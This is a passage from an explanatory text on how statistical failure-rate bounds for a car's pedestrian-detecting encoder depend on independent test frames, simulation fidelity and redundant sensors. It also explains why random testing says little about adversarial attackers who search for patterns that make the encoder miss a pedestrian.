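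The bound depends on the frames being independent. Three thousand frames could come from 100 approaches to a crossing, with 30 frames each. If the encoder tends to miss a pedestrian either throughout an approach or not at all, the test provides little more evidence than 100 independent frames would, and the bound is about 3%. The bound also applies only to the mix of scenes in the test. If 60 of the 3,000 frames show someone in dark clothing at night, those frames alone support a bound of 4.9% for that group.

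Simulation makes it practical to test millions of scenes, but the bound then applies to simulated pedestrians. A June 2026 proposal to amend the GTR, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the limits of each simulation tool. For an encoder, one of those limits is how closely its outputs for simulated and real pedestrians match. The carmaker can measure this by recreating recorded scenes in the simulator and comparing the outputs.

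A second system reduces the number of tests needed if its errors are independent of the encoder's. If a lidar detector missed only 1% of the pedestrians that the encoder missed, the 0.1% bound would fall to 0.001% for the two together. The carmaker would have to measure that 1% rate on pedestrians the encoder actually missed, since fog or a parked van may hide a pedestrian from both.

This arithmetic does not apply to an attacker, who does not pick scenes at random. If one roadside pattern in a billion makes the encoder miss a pedestrian, a test with 3,000 random patterns would almost certainly find none, but an attacker who can search for such a pattern may use it every day. The camouflaged car in CARLA showed the same difference between random and computed patterns.

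The carmaker can still test against attackers and report, for example, that a team with full access to the weights, a stated amount of computing power and a patch of a stated size failed to hide the pedestrian. This is useful evidence about attackers who use similar methods and have the same resources or fewer, but it doesn't give a failure rate. The carmaker also has to repeat the test when someone publishes a stronger attack.
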